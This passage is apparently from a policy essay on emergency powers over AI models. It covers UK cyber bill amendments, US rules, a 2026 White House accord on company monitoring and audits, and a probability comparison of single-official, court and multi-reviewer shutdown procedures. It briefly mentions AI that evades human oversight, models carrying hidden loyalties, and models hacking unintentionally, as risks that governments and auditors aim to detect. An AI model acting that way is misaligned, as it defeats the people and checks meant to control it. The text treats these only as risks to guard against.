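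The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June and rejected a proposal for a strategy on dependence on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's clause apparently did not enter the bill either, since Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords. He and Baroness Kidron also proposed adding AI products to the digital services the bill regulates, according to a UK Parliament amendment list.

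Ministers moved some way towards these proposals in the autumn. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October the government promised to look at stronger protection against AI that evades human oversight, and at how to identify and report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

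A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and industry consultation to follow. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes much broader powers, under which officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refused.

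Smith objects that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate the amendment, on 26 October. She also fears that more regulation would delay Britain's access to new models, which its companies need to find and fix security flaws. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

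Britain's dependence on foreign models also limits any shutdown power. A minister could close a data centre in Slough but could only try to block British access to a model running in Virginia. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports an emergency power but says in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that foreign suppliers already have an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. Civo would benefit if customers agreed, but the June order supports his point.

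In the United States, California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law does not authorise officials to shut down a model. An AI Kill Switch Act was at a very early stage in Congress in 2026. According to the R Street Institute, industry objections led the president to drop a planned 90-day review period before he signed the executive order of 2 June.

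The details of the voluntary review that replaced it were still confidential in September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Trump in an open letter to publish them (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While they are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing developers alike.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not refer only to future systems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its main terms:

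- Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking by the models themselves.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently.
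- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the auditors' reports and oversee the process.

The accord is voluntary, but it says that turning these steps into law "may make sense" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as a call for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

If the companies keep their promises, outside auditors will have a better chance of finding a dangerous ability or a hidden loyalty. The board committee is a weaker check where one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign the accord. It also sets no limits on the government, so it would not have changed how Commerce acted in June.

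### A credible warning on a Friday afternoon

Suppose a respected laboratory tells the US government that a model with 100 million users can help almost anyone disable a hospital's computers. The laboratory has made the attack work once. The developer says that the test relied on unusual conditions and that the attack would fail in a real hospital.

The government could use an executive letter to take the model offline that night, without first giving the developer a hearing. The developer's customers would lose their service even if the laboratory's report was wrong. Officials may still be right to act before they are sure. If they think the report has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, a day's shutdown is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent if the report is correct is more than ten times the harm it would do to users.

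A wave of attacks on hospitals could easily meet that test. But if other public models have the same capabilities, H is close to zero, because attackers would use those instead. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. An official working alone on a Friday night may not have time to check it, and has little reason to withdraw the letter quickly if it turns out to be correct.

A court order could be almost as fast if Congress gave the government a law to sue under. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for at most 14 days. If the judge signs it on Friday night, the developer is treated little better than under a letter, though the order has an end date and the judge must give reasons. If the judge waits for a hearing on Monday, the developer can present its own tests, but attackers can use the model over the weekend.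 Customers like Legion, which may suffer more than the developer, would have little say in either case.

The result of a multi-party rule depends on how many people must agree. Suppose five reviewers each recognise a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly condemn a harmless one 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the chances are as follows.

| Who can stop the model | Dangerous model stopped | Harmless model stopped |
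|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% |
| Any one of five reviewers | 99.97% | 67% |
| Three of five reviewers | 94% | 6% |
| All five reviewers | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of five reviewers to agree does better than relying on a single official on both counts. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who read the same laboratory report would tend to make the same mistakes. They also need time to study the report, so a single official can act sooner.

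The best arrangement would probably combine these procedures. One official could order a pause of up to 72 hours, limited to the dangerous function if the developer could isolate it. Three of five reviewers would have to confirm the order within that time. Any longer pause would need approval from a judge, who would first hear from the developer and its customers. A government could still abuse this by ordering one short pause after another, so the law should require new evidence for each.
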